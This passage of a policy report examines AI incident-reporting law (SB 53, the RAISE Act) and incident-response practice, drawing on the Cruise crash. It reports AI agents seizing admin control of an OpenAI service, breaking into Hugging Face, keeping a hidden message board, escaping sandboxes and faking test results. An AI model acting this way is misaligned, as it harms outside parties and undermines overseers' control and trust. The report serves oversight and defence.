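If the break-in had met the American definition, California would have given OpenAI until 4 August to report it, two weeks after the company told the public. Illinois's 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July. If the trigger had been the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI, the 72 hours could have started on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. The report would then have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into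 Hugging Face. A report alone would not have stopped the break-in, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had already done.

### Calls to change the California law

Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure in July, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong. But he later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because it offered several ways to trigger a report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

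Wiener's claim is plausible but not certain. SB 1047 would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident", according to LegiPlex's summary, and the definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and lawyers could have argued over that phrase much as they now argue over SB 53's. Wiener was also running for Congress, partly on his record on AI safety.

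At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A developer that decides an incident falls below the threshold does not have to tell the state about the incident or the decision. If Cal OES receives few reports, it therefore cannot easily tell whether few reportable incidents occurred or developers interpreted the threshold in their own favor.

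OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This request weakens the argument that the industry could not cope with a stricter law. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to ask. It had just suffered a very embarrassing incident, and a stricter law would bind its competitors too. It had also announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself (Fortune, 2026), so it could expect more scrutiny either way.

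Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is true of some parts of the law. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. But this review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no general power to revise that definition. New York's office, by contrast, can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to IRMI.

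On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A governor's order cannot amend a statute, so widening SB 53's definition still requires the Legislature.

In November, the Carnegie Endowment published the most detailed advice on carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). *Trust but Verify* calls the law a critical first step and argues that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats triage, the sorting of incident reports by urgency, as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. The advice carries some weight with both the state and AI developers, since one of the report's writers now works for Cal OES, another works for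 Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against fixing technical standards in law, but a weaker one for the present incident definition, which is itself a detailed rule and is already out of date.

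Section 111 of the proposed Great American AI Act would create federal incident-reporting duties similar to those in California and New York, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If it copied the states' definition of an incident, it would leave out the same incidents they do. SB 53 already lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of California's, so a developer might not have to file twice.

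### Harm or behaviour as the trigger

These disputes reflect a choice between two kinds of reporting trigger. A law can require a report when a system has done a certain amount of harm, or when it has behaved in a certain way, whether or not it harmed anyone.

Harm is easier to recognise, because a company and a regulator will usually agree on whether someone died. A harm-based rule also produces few reports about trivial events. But it excludes near misses, such as when Uber's car ran a red light in San Francisco in 2016. Arnold and Llerena argue that a very high threshold makes a harm-based rule almost pointless, because the public will hear about a disaster that kills 50 people without a reporting law.

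SB 53's findings support requiring reports before anyone is injured. The Legislature wrote that timely reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a risk is no longer just emerging once it has injured someone.

A behaviour-based trigger can give earlier warning, and New York nearly had one. According to Mondaq, the original RAISE Act required a report within 72 hours when certain events suggested that a model could cause critical harm, even if it had not yet caused any. These events included unauthorised access to a model's weights and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The 2026 amendments replaced those triggers with California's.

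The drawback is that behaviour takes more judgement to classify. Arnold and Llerena describe a METR test in which a model had to update a web app and instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. That could be an attempt to deceive the testers or just a poor shortcut, and a developer could spend days deciding which. METR also found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt required a report, developers would file reports constantly, and most would be of little use in judging danger to the public.

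SB 53 combines the weaknesses of both approaches. Its harm thresholds exclude nearly all near misses, and its one behavioural test depends on deception and catastrophic risk, two of the hardest things to judge in the first days after an incident. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether an event meets these conditions without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

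A better trigger, like NHTSA's, would depend on what happened rather than why. It could require a report whenever a model enters an outsider's computer, uses a password nobody gave it, or reaches the internet from a test meant to be offline. It would still miss some subtle deception, so it should supplement the deception test.

### Whether regulators would be flooded

A Cal OES spokesperson defended a narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This concern is fair, because a small office that receives thousands of minor reports may overlook the important one, and paperwork during an emergency takes engineers' time away from stopping the model.

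How serious the problem would be depends on the rule's wording. A rule covering any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system or account would have produced roughly 25 reports from the break-ins that developers and AISI acknowledged in 2026. By comparison, NHTSA expects more than 6,500 five-day crash reports a year. Anthropic's first search found about one break-in per 47,000 test runs. The AI figures cover only the cases that somebody found, and the number could rise quickly as agents do more work with open internet access. In AISI's tests, which allowed such access, agents took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in about 8 percent of runs. Even so, a regulator could read a few hundred short reports a year.

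If a rule covered every escape from a sandbox or every attempt to cheat, the usual answer would be tiered reporting, in which the deadline and level of detail depend on how serious the event is. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring brief reports for a broad range of events and burdensome disclosures for only a narrow range. They would let developers report many events periodically. Where a full report would interfere with the emergency response, they would ask for a simple notice first and the details later.

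A sensible version for frontier developers might have three tiers. If people are in danger or an attack is still under way, the developer would notify an authority within 24 hours, even if it knows little else. If a model has entered an outsider's system, or someone has stolen a model's weights, the developer would file a short factual report within five days, which matches the EU code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches. The developer would report contained near misses as a quarterly count, along with the number of test runs and how many of them it searched. California could add this count to the internal-use summaries that large developers already send every three months.

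Tiers still require judgement, because a developer could put an awkward incident in the quarterly count when it belonged in a five-day report. A regulator would need the power to ask for the details behind any entry, and staff who could understand the answers. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports will achieve little if they stay inside a state agency with limited authority. They want states to share reports with federal bodies and close allies. They note that Article 78 of the EU AI Act already allows the EU to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

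Broader rules could also discourage developers from looking for problems, since a company that searches its transcripts thoroughly will have more to report. Publishing anonymised counts, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, would reduce the embarrassment of reporting many incidents. Requiring a minimum level of searching would address the problem more directly.

A developer can adopt the broader trigger without new legislation by reporting every unauthorised entry into an outsider's system, and recording its reasons whenever it concludes that an incident falls below the legal threshold. This is slightly risky under SB 53, because its exemption from public records law covers reports of critical safety incidents and may not cover voluntary reports of less serious ones. A developer could deal with that risk by leaving the method of attack out of the written report and offering to brief officials on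 it separately. The Legislature could remove the risk by extending the exemption to voluntary reports.

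## Establishing the facts in the first hours

A company that has only days to report an incident can include only what its staff have found out and passed on by then. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise had evidence within seconds that its car had dragged the pedestrian, but more than six hours passed before an employee pointed this out to the rest of the company. When Cruise briefed officials the next morning, its leaders knew about the dragging, but some of the people giving the briefings apparently did not.

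The details come from Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise published in January 2024. The law firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. It was working for Cruise and its parent company, but many of the times below come from messages and computer files, which are more reliable than memory. Luu, an engineer who writes about technology companies, set out the full timeline in his notes on the report.

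### Cruise's night, hour by hour

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The crash. The car sends a three-second video with sound to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. |
| 9:32 p.m. | The car sends a 14-second video of the collision, which ends before the dragging. |
| 9:49 p.m. | Cruise's incident team rates the crash "Sev-1", a minor collision, and opens a virtual "war room" with about 20 people. |
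| 10:17 p.m. | Contractors reach the scene. One of them photographs a trail of blood. |
| 11:31 p.m. | Cruise raises the rating to "Sev-0", the top level, and pages up to 200 more employees. |
| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issues a press statement about the Nissan's role. It does not mention the dragging. |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video, which shows the dragging, is ready. Nobody receives an alert. |
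| 2:23 a.m. | The contractor's photographs are in Cruise's incident database. |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells the war room that the car moved after the impact. |
| 6:00 a.m. | The crisis management team discusses the dragging, with more than 100 people present. |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive the alert about the full video. |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and leave the press statement as it is. |
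| 10:05 a.m. | Cruise gives its first briefing, to the mayor's office. |
| 6:05 p.m. | The crisis management team meets for the last time. |

Cruise's first severity rating was far too low. At 9:40, firefighters were using heavy rescue tools to free the woman. Nine minutes later, the incident team rated the crash as minor, and it took another hour and 42 minutes to correct the rating. Koopman attributes the mistake to the remote assistance centre, but the words he relies on come from a discussion of why the car moved, so they may describe how the software classified the impact. Either way, a phone call to someone at the scene would have shown the team how serious the crash was.

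### Where the information stopped

The remote assistance centre received the first evidence of the dragging. Hourly workers there watched the fleet around the clock, according to Fortune (2024). They connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still moving. A Cruise employee who later interviewed them noted that one operator had seen the pedestrian land on the hood and could "see and hear the bumps", and that another had seen that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Eight minutes after the crash, rescuers asked the centre through the car's communication link to keep the car still while they freed her.

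Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. This goes a little further than the notes, in which one operator described the impact and the other the movement. Neither necessarily realised that the woman was under the car as it pulled over. Fortune reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team had seen. Still, anyone who had spoken to both operators that night would have had good reason to ask whether the car had dragged her.

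Cruise did not interview the two operators until 10 and 12 October, more than a week after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel learned of them only after Cruise announced in December that it was laying off about a quarter of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm also could not interview four contractors who had been at the scene. A company that expects an investigation should interview its witnesses before it dismisses them.

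The contractor who photographed the scene had the clearest evidence. He found blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. Staff normally posted such material to a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Cruise told him to bring his company phone to one of its buildings instead, which he believed was to protect the woman's privacy. Protecting her privacy was reasonable, but he could have described the scene to the incident team by phone without sharing pictures. More than 100 employees opened the incident database from 5:11 a.m. onwards, but its records do not show who looked at his photographs.

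The delay with the video came from how Cruise's system alerted staff. Cruise got the car back to its building at 1:30 a.m. and began copying its data. The system gave the crash recording priority, so the full video was ready 44 minutes later. But it alerted staff only after all the car's data had uploaded, including recordings of other incidents. In the meantime, employees kept cutting clips from the 14-second video. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, finished one for the government affairs team at 3:21 a.m., more than an hour after the full video became available.

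Wood discovered the dragging 24 minutes later, from data the remote assistance centre had held since the crash. The data showed that the car stopped beside the Nissan and then moved forward another one or two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, Wood replied, "I believe so."

An alert at 2:14 a.m. would have reached Cruise about an hour and a half before Wood's message, but still too late for the press statement. Only the contractor and the remote operators could have told the company about the dragging in time for the statement, so failing to question them was the more serious mistake.

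### More than 200 people and no one in charge

Cruise had a playbook for its most serious incidents that assigned roles to an incident commander and several teams. One interviewee told the law firm Quinn Emanuel that staff had "aborted" the playbook because it was "too manually intensive", and the firm found other evidence to support this. Instead, more than 200 employees joined and left the virtual war room during the night and the following day.

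Cruise staff in the war room were supposed to work out what had happened, but they soon concentrated on the press. "We are under siege," one executive wrote. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car alone, partly because the fire department had not mentioned the Nissan in its statement. Cruise counted 165 pieces of coverage, its highest total for any incident.

The 14-second video proved that the stories were wrong, as the executives believed. But it ended before the dragging, so it could not show whether Cruise's own account was complete. The fire department had also reported finding the woman "pinned beneath" the car, which was a reason to ask what the car had done after hitting her.

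Cruise's leaders still put the press first after Wood's discovery. At 6:25 a.m. the chief operating officer told six other leaders that the car had moved after the impact. According to Luu, chief executive Kyle Vogt replied by suggesting a simulation of how a Cruise car would have behaved in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful". The leaders now had the facts and chose not to change the press statement, so better fact-finding could not have prevented what followed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) argues that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally, and that Quinn Emanuel softened this in its conclusions.

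Many people at Cruise knew about the dragging by then. Seventy-seven employees were in the Slack channel when Wood posted his message, and 109 people attended the two early leadership meetings, not counting those in five conference rooms. Yet the vice-president of global government affairs told Quinn Emanuel that she had not known about the dragging when she briefed the mayor's transport adviser. She first noticed the car's second movement while showing the adviser the video. Wood was in the same meeting and did not bring it up. The chief legal officer also went into briefings without knowing. That afternoon, according to Luu, the video shocked two of the four employees who met city officials.

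These accounts rely on the employees' own recollections, and it is easier for employees to say they did not know than to explain why they stayed silent. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the staff who met officials "knew or should have known". But some of them quite plausibly missed the news, because Wood had posted it in a busy channel in the middle of the night and nobody was responsible for making sure that the people speaking to officials had read it.

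Quinn Emanuel summed up the problem as "no captain of the ship". Senior leaders missed important meetings, and each team prepared for its briefings separately. Less than 24 hours after the crash, Vogt and the chief operating officer closed the war room. Some employees suggested keeping a smaller team, and the chief legal officer supported the idea, but Cruise never set one up. Reporters and regulators kept asking questions for weeks. After the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, Vogt wrote that he remembered "getting inconsistent reports as to what was shared".

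### Recommendations on command and fact-finding

The law firm Quinn Emanuel advised Cruise to replace its crisis organisation with a small team from several departments, led by one person. The team should have the authority to find out what happened in an accident. It should also make sure that anyone speaking to officials or reporters has the latest information, and it should stay in place until the crisis is over. The firm also advised Cruise to revise its response plan and actually follow it, and to consider hiring investigators, such as former police officers, to gather facts quickly.

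Koopman recommends that a response plan specify what the remote centre must tell the crisis team and when, and that the centre log these messages as it sends them. He found no sign that Cruise had methodically preserved evidence such as the car's configuration and staff communications. He also recommends regular practice, and suggests that someone with no stake in the company's version of events coordinate its public statements.

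The case for putting a small team in charge is strong, but the large war room had one advantage. Wood could post his discovery where dozens of people would see it, and a colleague drew out the most important fact by asking a question. A good arrangement would keep a channel open to everyone and assign a few people to read it and act on it.

Quinn Emanuel also wanted the investigators to be employees rather than contractors, for better oversight and training. This is sensible, but that night the contractors had the best early evidence, and the employees running the response failed to ask them for it.

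Luu argues that Cruise's behaviour would be normal at a technology company, and that Cruise was probably more open than most of the large ones. This is his own impression, but it may apply to AI developers, which come from the same industry. He also quotes a retired self-driving executive who thinks companies become good at handling incidents by dealing properly with many small ones. If the executive is right, AI developers should use their near misses as practice.

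### What frontier developers have published

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for the companies' published frameworks for reporting serious incidents. It recorded "no information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute was assessing what the companies had made public, so they may still have had internal plans.

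Two companies described their incident response in a survey by the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI reported that it had response leads, staff on call and thresholds for escalation, and that it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a more specific answer, reporting that it had a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster and a written plan, and had held at least one live drill in the previous year. These are the companies' own descriptions, but Z.ai's answer includes several things that Cruise lacked or ignored.

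Anthropic and OpenAI have published more since then, largely because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers how it responds to safety incidents, among other subjects. OpenAI (2026) released its equivalent on 28 May.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. The plan has procedures for deciding whether an event is an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then look for the root cause and the extent of the harm, and write a retrospective "if needed". The framework does not specify who leads the response, which logs staff must preserve or who keeps the record of established facts, though the full plan may.

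OpenAI's experience that summer shows the limits of having a plan. The company later disclosed that an agent had gained unintended internet access on 26 May, two days before the framework came out. As at Cruise, the leaders of the July response lacked information that colleagues already had. They did not know that the agents' message board existed.

Anthropic says that before its 2026 incidents it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but its software generally checked only a sample of transcripts after the evaluations ended. By the end of August, it says, it had built software that detects when a model is trying to escape a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor their runs continuously and stop any that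 exceed their permitted limits.

### Who may declare an incident

A frontier developer should let anyone who runs or monitors a test, including contractors, declare an incident. Automatic monitors should be able to stop a run without waiting for a person, because an AI agent can do a lot of damage in the time it takes someone to join a call.

The severity rating should be easy to raise and harder to lower. The first rating should reflect the worst outcome that fits the known facts. Only the person leading the response should be able to lower it, and only in writing and after speaking to someone who saw what happened. Cruise's first rating was too low, and OpenAI's on-call staff decided in June that a test could continue. Anthropic found a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

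This rule will interrupt some harmless tests, and staff may come to resent it. But a developer can usually restart a test, and a short pause does little harm compared with a break-in.

The developer also needs to know who is leading at any moment. The safety officer on duty could take charge first, hand over to a senior executive if the incident is serious, and log the time of the handover. The leader should have the power to stop related work. On the afternoon after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify a pause, and the cars kept driving with the same flaw for about three more weeks.

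### Which logs to freeze, and for how long

Repairs can destroy evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that when it rebuilt the service that its agents had taken over in early July, it also cleared the agents' message board. The people best placed to discover the board that week erased it before they understood what it was. OpenAI evidently had other records, because it later traced the board back to 12 May.

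As soon as someone declares an incident, the developer should stop all automatic deletion of:

- transcripts of the affected runs, including the model's written reasoning, and of other runs that used the same systems
- the exact version of the model, its instructions and the settings of the sandbox
- network traffic and records of the passwords and accounts that the model used
- alerts from monitoring software, and the messages that staff wrote about them

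Staff should also copy any affected service before they repair it. If an attack is still under way, they should cut the connection before making the copy. Because these files may contain stolen passwords and methods of attack, only a small group should have access to them, and the system should record who opens each file, which Cruise's database could not do.

The freeze has to cover more than the hours in which the harm happened. Anthropic says its agreement with METR lets METR see transcripts from outside that period. Developers also have to keep logs long enough to find incidents that went unnoticed at first. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it might never have found its January incident.

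A developer should keep the transcripts of risky tests for at least a year, even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. Five years is a reasonable minimum for records of a declared incident. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to keep incident documentation for that long, according to the Future of Life Institute. If an investigation or lawsuit is still open after five years, the developer should keep everything until it ends.

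### Who interviews the people running the test

The people who ran the test should give their accounts within a day, while they still remember the details and before they have read the company's version of events. Two interviewers from outside the testing team would work well: someone experienced in questioning witnesses, and an engineer who can follow the technical answers. Quinn Emanuel suggested former police officers for Cruise, who could question the witnesses but probably couldn't follow the technical answers.

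The interviewers should speak to everyone who saw the run or received an alert about it, including anyone who decided to let it continue. They should start with open questions, such as what the person saw and what seemed odd, because a narrow question can get a misleading answer. If someone had asked Cruise's remote operators only whether the car had hit the pedestrian, the operators could have answered truthfully without mentioning that the car had moved afterward.

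Contractors may know things that a developer does not, and they can be hard to reach once their work ends. Irregular, for example, would have known things about its sandboxes that the AI developers did not. A developer's contracts should require outside testers to preserve their logs and make their staff available for interviews, and should extend the protection for honest mistakes to those staff.

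### Who holds the record of known facts

One person should keep a single written record of what the company knows, and should have no other duties during the response. Each entry should give the fact, how certain it is, the source and the time. As in the near-miss log, the model's own explanation should stay separate from the facts. When an entry turns out to be wrong, the record keeper should mark it as wrong and leave it visible.

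Such a record could have prevented Cruise's worst mistake with the press. Just after midnight, the communications team wrote that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. A record keeper would have asked for the source and might have found that the only video available ended too early to support the claim. At 3:45 a.m., the entry would have changed to "false". Anyone briefing an official or a reporter would first have to read the latest version and confirm that they had.

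A written record could become evidence in a lawsuit, and company lawyers may object to keeping one for that reason. But avoiding a record offers little protection, since employees will write to each other anyway. Cruise's staff discussed the dragging in dozens of private messages, many of which the company later published. A careful record would at least show which statements were guesses at the time.

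The record should also list everyone outside the company who has received information, what they were told, and when. If a fact changes, the person leading the response can then see who needs a correction.

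## Briefing regulators, filing reports and correcting them

On 3 October 2023, the day after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's staff described it to eight public bodies and at least eleven news outlets. Only three, all city agencies that met Cruise together, learned during their briefing that the car had dragged the pedestrian. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise published, senior leaders never brought the briefing teams together to compare what officials had seen and asked, so they didn't notice that only some officials had learned of the dragging.

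### Four briefings and a phone call

Cruise used the same plan for every briefing. An employee would summarise the crash, and Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, would play the 45-second video from the car's nine cameras. Cruise's staff would then wait for questions. They called this letting the video "speak for itself". The plan could inform officials about the car's second movement only if they saw the whole video, noticed the movement seconds after watching a woman get hit, and thought to ask about it.

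| Audience | Time on 3 October | What Cruise presented | When it got the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 10:05 a.m. | Full video over a faulty connection | Asked for nothing further |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | Full video, which cut out before the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| DMV and highway patrol | 11:30 a.m. | Disputed: full video with faults, or footage ending at the first stop | 13 October |
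| CPUC | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | Spoken summary; an offer of the video is disputed | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire | 3:30 p.m. | Full video, no faults | Watched it in the briefing |
| Reporters | All day | 21-second clip that ends before the dragging | Not offered |

Quinn Emanuel gives the time of the mayor's briefing as 9:05 in one place and 10:05 in another. The later time is more likely, because Wood was preparing for the NHTSA briefing at 9:05. If so, he met the mayor's transport adviser soon after a discussion of the dragging and did not mention it. A Cruise vice-president recalled that the adviser noticed the car moving again but did not ask about it.

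Cruise's later silence is harder to excuse because its team had discussed the car's movement while preparing to brief NHTSA. In the 9:05 meeting, according to an employee's notes, the deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue candidly" and something Cruise would need to explain. The team considered showing a shorter clip but chose the full video because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". They drafted an answer about the movement but planned to give it only if asked. They also drafted an answer that Cruise had "not identified a fault in AV response".

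Before the meeting, an NHTSA official emailed a list of topics that included how the car behaved "following impact" and whether the system or the remote assistant could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. A senior Cruise employee later defended the briefing by saying that NHTSA could have asked questions, but with that email NHTSA had, in effect, already asked for the explanation that Cruise's team was holding back.

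Wood played the video two or three times from his home computer, but it kept freezing or going blank. At least two attendees remembered that during one playing he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. An official asked whether remote assistance and the sensors could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and Wood said both could. His answer about the sensors overstated their ability, since the software had detected her legs only briefly.

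Several people also remembered a remark that "the last thing you would want to do" was move with a pedestrian underneath, though they disagreed about whether Wood or an NHTSA official said it first. The remark was probably about keeping the car still during the rescue. But officials could easily have taken it to mean that the car had never moved with her underneath, and nobody from Cruise corrected that impression.

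Some of the team knew straight away that NHTSA had missed the main fact. One of Cruise's lawyers told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA had the complete version. Someone marked the question about the movement "Not discussed" in the team's talking points. At 1:40 p.m. Cruise sent the full video through a link NHTSA had provided, without mentioning the dragging. NHTSA confirms that it discovered what Cruise had left out when it watched the video.

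The DMV depended even more on what Cruise's staff chose to tell it, because Cruise had concluded that its type of permit did not require it to file a written description of the crash with the department. At 8:28 a.m. Cruise's senior vice-president of government affairs emailed the DMV's director a summary that left out the dragging. The vice-president had not been at the early meetings where colleagues discussed the dragging.

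Two Cruise attendees recalled that Wood mentioned at the 11:30 briefing that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe, controlled stop. An official who knew the term might have understood that the car had tried to pull over, but could not have learned from it that a woman was underneath. The phrase does not appear in notes from the meeting.

Cruise briefed the CPUC only by phone. The Cruise employee who made the call says he offered to play the video and warned that it was hard to watch, but the CPUC analyst declined. The analyst said in a sworn declaration that the employee made no such offer. Cruise's internal messages from 10 October, before the dispute arose, support the employee's version, though they probably repeat what he had told colleagues. Both agree that he didn't mention the dragging. Cruise sent the video on 19 October with its answers to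 the CPUC's written questions, but those answers still said only that the car "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition" by pulling out of the lane.

Cruise's government affairs leaders had been reluctant to show the video to the city's transport agency, which they regarded as hostile and likely to leak. They showed it anyway at 3:30 p.m. Cruise's staff volunteered no more than they had that morning, but this time the connection held and the officials could see the video. They asked to see it again, and Wood played it as many as half a dozen times. One official asked whether it really showed the car moving "with the woman underneath it". Cruise's staff said yes and answered further questions.

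### The ten days before the DMV had the video

In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California DMV wrote that the footage its officials saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned of the later movement only from another government agency. They received the complete footage on 13 October.

The DMV does not seem to have asked for a copy in the first week of those ten days. It asked on 10 October and set a deadline of midnight that night. It wanted footage from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the impact and running until the police told Cruise to disable the car. Cruise's staff debated what to send, citing legal concerns, and let the deadline pass. They then asked to show the video in a meeting before uploading it.

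On 13 October Wood presented a nine-minute recording from six cameras. It lacked the low front views that showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. A DMV official reportedly objected immediately: "this is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day.

The DMV had asked for a longer recording, so some delay in assembling it was reasonable. But Cruise had sent the 45-second version to NHTSA on 3 October and could have sent the DMV the same file that afternoon. By making the DMV ask, and then bringing the wrong footage, Cruise made an innocent explanation much harder to believe. At a meeting on 16 October, one DMV official said Cruise had "misled" them. A highway patrol official said Cruise had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things they had not asked about.

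### The clip for reporters

Cruise showed the press less than it showed any regulator. On the night of the crash, its staff made a 21-second clip by slowing down part of the 14-second video that the car had sent from the street. The clip showed the Nissan hitting the woman and ended at about the moment the Cruise car reached her. Cruise played it to reporters over shared screens, so they could not keep a copy.

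The police had an incomplete video too. Officers let Cruise take the car back to its own building instead of impounding it, and in exchange Cruise gave them the 14-second version, which ends before the dragging. Nobody at Cruise's headquarters is known to have understood at that point what the video left out.

The communications team also gave reporters a line to use without naming its source: "The AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." After the 6:45 a.m. leadership meeting, senior members of the team knew this was wrong, but they kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon. CNBC, ABC News and Engadget published versions of it. An employee describing the leaders' decision wrote that they were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

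On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise to let him watch the video so he could check a claim by Aaron Peskin, a city politician, that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise decided not to respond, and Forbes published Peskin's account the next day. The false line stayed in the press team's notes until 13 October, when an employee who was about to reuse it asked a lawyer, who replied, "I don't think we can say this."

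Cruise's vice-president of communications maintained that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Companies do owe reporters less than they owe regulators, and declining to release distressing footage is defensible, but any description a company chooses to give of an event has to be truthful. Cruise could have withdrawn the line that morning without showing anyone the video.

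### Three reports to NHTSA

Cruise also had to report the crash in writing under the Standing General Order. It gave most of that job to a paralegal, who had not heard about the dragging. At 11:30 a.m. on 3 October he sent a draft for approval to the director of communications and two lawyers, one of whom was the deputy general counsel who had raised the movement that morning. Someone changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and cut a line saying that the car was undamaged. Nobody discussed adding the dragging. The paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after a colleague had sent NHTSA the full video.

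The second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues on Slack whether there were "any updates to this incident", and in particular any news of the pedestrian. An employee who dealt with the police answered, "Unfortunately no." The employee meant he had no news of her condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. He checked the incident database, saw nothing new, and filed a report that repeated the earlier narrative and added, "There are no updates related to this incident since the original submission". Cruise did not require anyone to review it. Quinn Emanuel dates this report to 10 October, while NHTSA's *Consent Order* gives 11 October.

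The sentence about updates was arguably true, because Cruise had learned about the dragging before it filed the first report and nothing important had changed since. But someone who checks only for new information since the last report will miss any fact that report left out. Cruise needed to check the second report against everything it knew.

On 13 October, Cruise's staff complained to NHTSA that it was opening an investigation even though they had been open with the agency. An NHTSA official told them that they had failed to disclose the movement in the first briefing. Cruise took another three weeks to correct its reports, and did so only after General Motors pressed it to. One of the lawyers who had reviewed the first draft thought a correction was unnecessary because Cruise was about to describe the movement in a separate recall filing.

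Cruise first mentioned the movement in a report under the order on 3 November, adding that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary". The new sentence did not give the distance or make clear that she was under the car.

### Why Cruise's reading of the form fails

Several employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had read the requirement narrowly. They thought a report was meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, and that its narrative needed to cover only the collision, not what the car did next.

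The form's instruction is "Provide a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's reading leaves out the post-crash details. If NHTSA wanted only notice that a crash had happened, it would not need a narrative, since the other fields already record the time, the vehicle and the injuries. The paralegal's own draft went beyond the collision by noting that the car was undamaged. The Cruise employee who had set up the reporting system was on holiday that week, and he thought the dragging belonged in the report.

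Even on Cruise's own terms, the reading that the crash ended when the car first stopped doesn't help much. The stop was only momentary, and the woman was in contact with the car throughout, so it is artificial to treat the car's driving on with her underneath as a separate event.

Cruise had a better argument, which was that it had given NHTSA the video. A draft answer for a staff meeting in late October said that the company had shown NHTSA the full video before filing and sent a copy the same day. Cruise did send the copy that day, but it had not shown NHTSA the full video before filing, and the lawyer who drafted the answer had himself written on 3 October that the video cut out. A video also doesn't replace the report's written narrative, which is the version that the public and other companies are likely to read.

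According to NHTSA, Cruise knew about the dragging in San Francisco when it filed both early reports but left it out. Cruise also reviewed its older filings and added details about the automated system's role to four of them, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. These additions suggest a general habit of reporting too little detail, which is less sinister than covering up one crash but would have affected more reports.

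### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, two of which rested at least partly on what Cruise had failed to disclose. One of those two was that the company had "misrepresented" safety information. Cruise insisted that it had shown the department everything.

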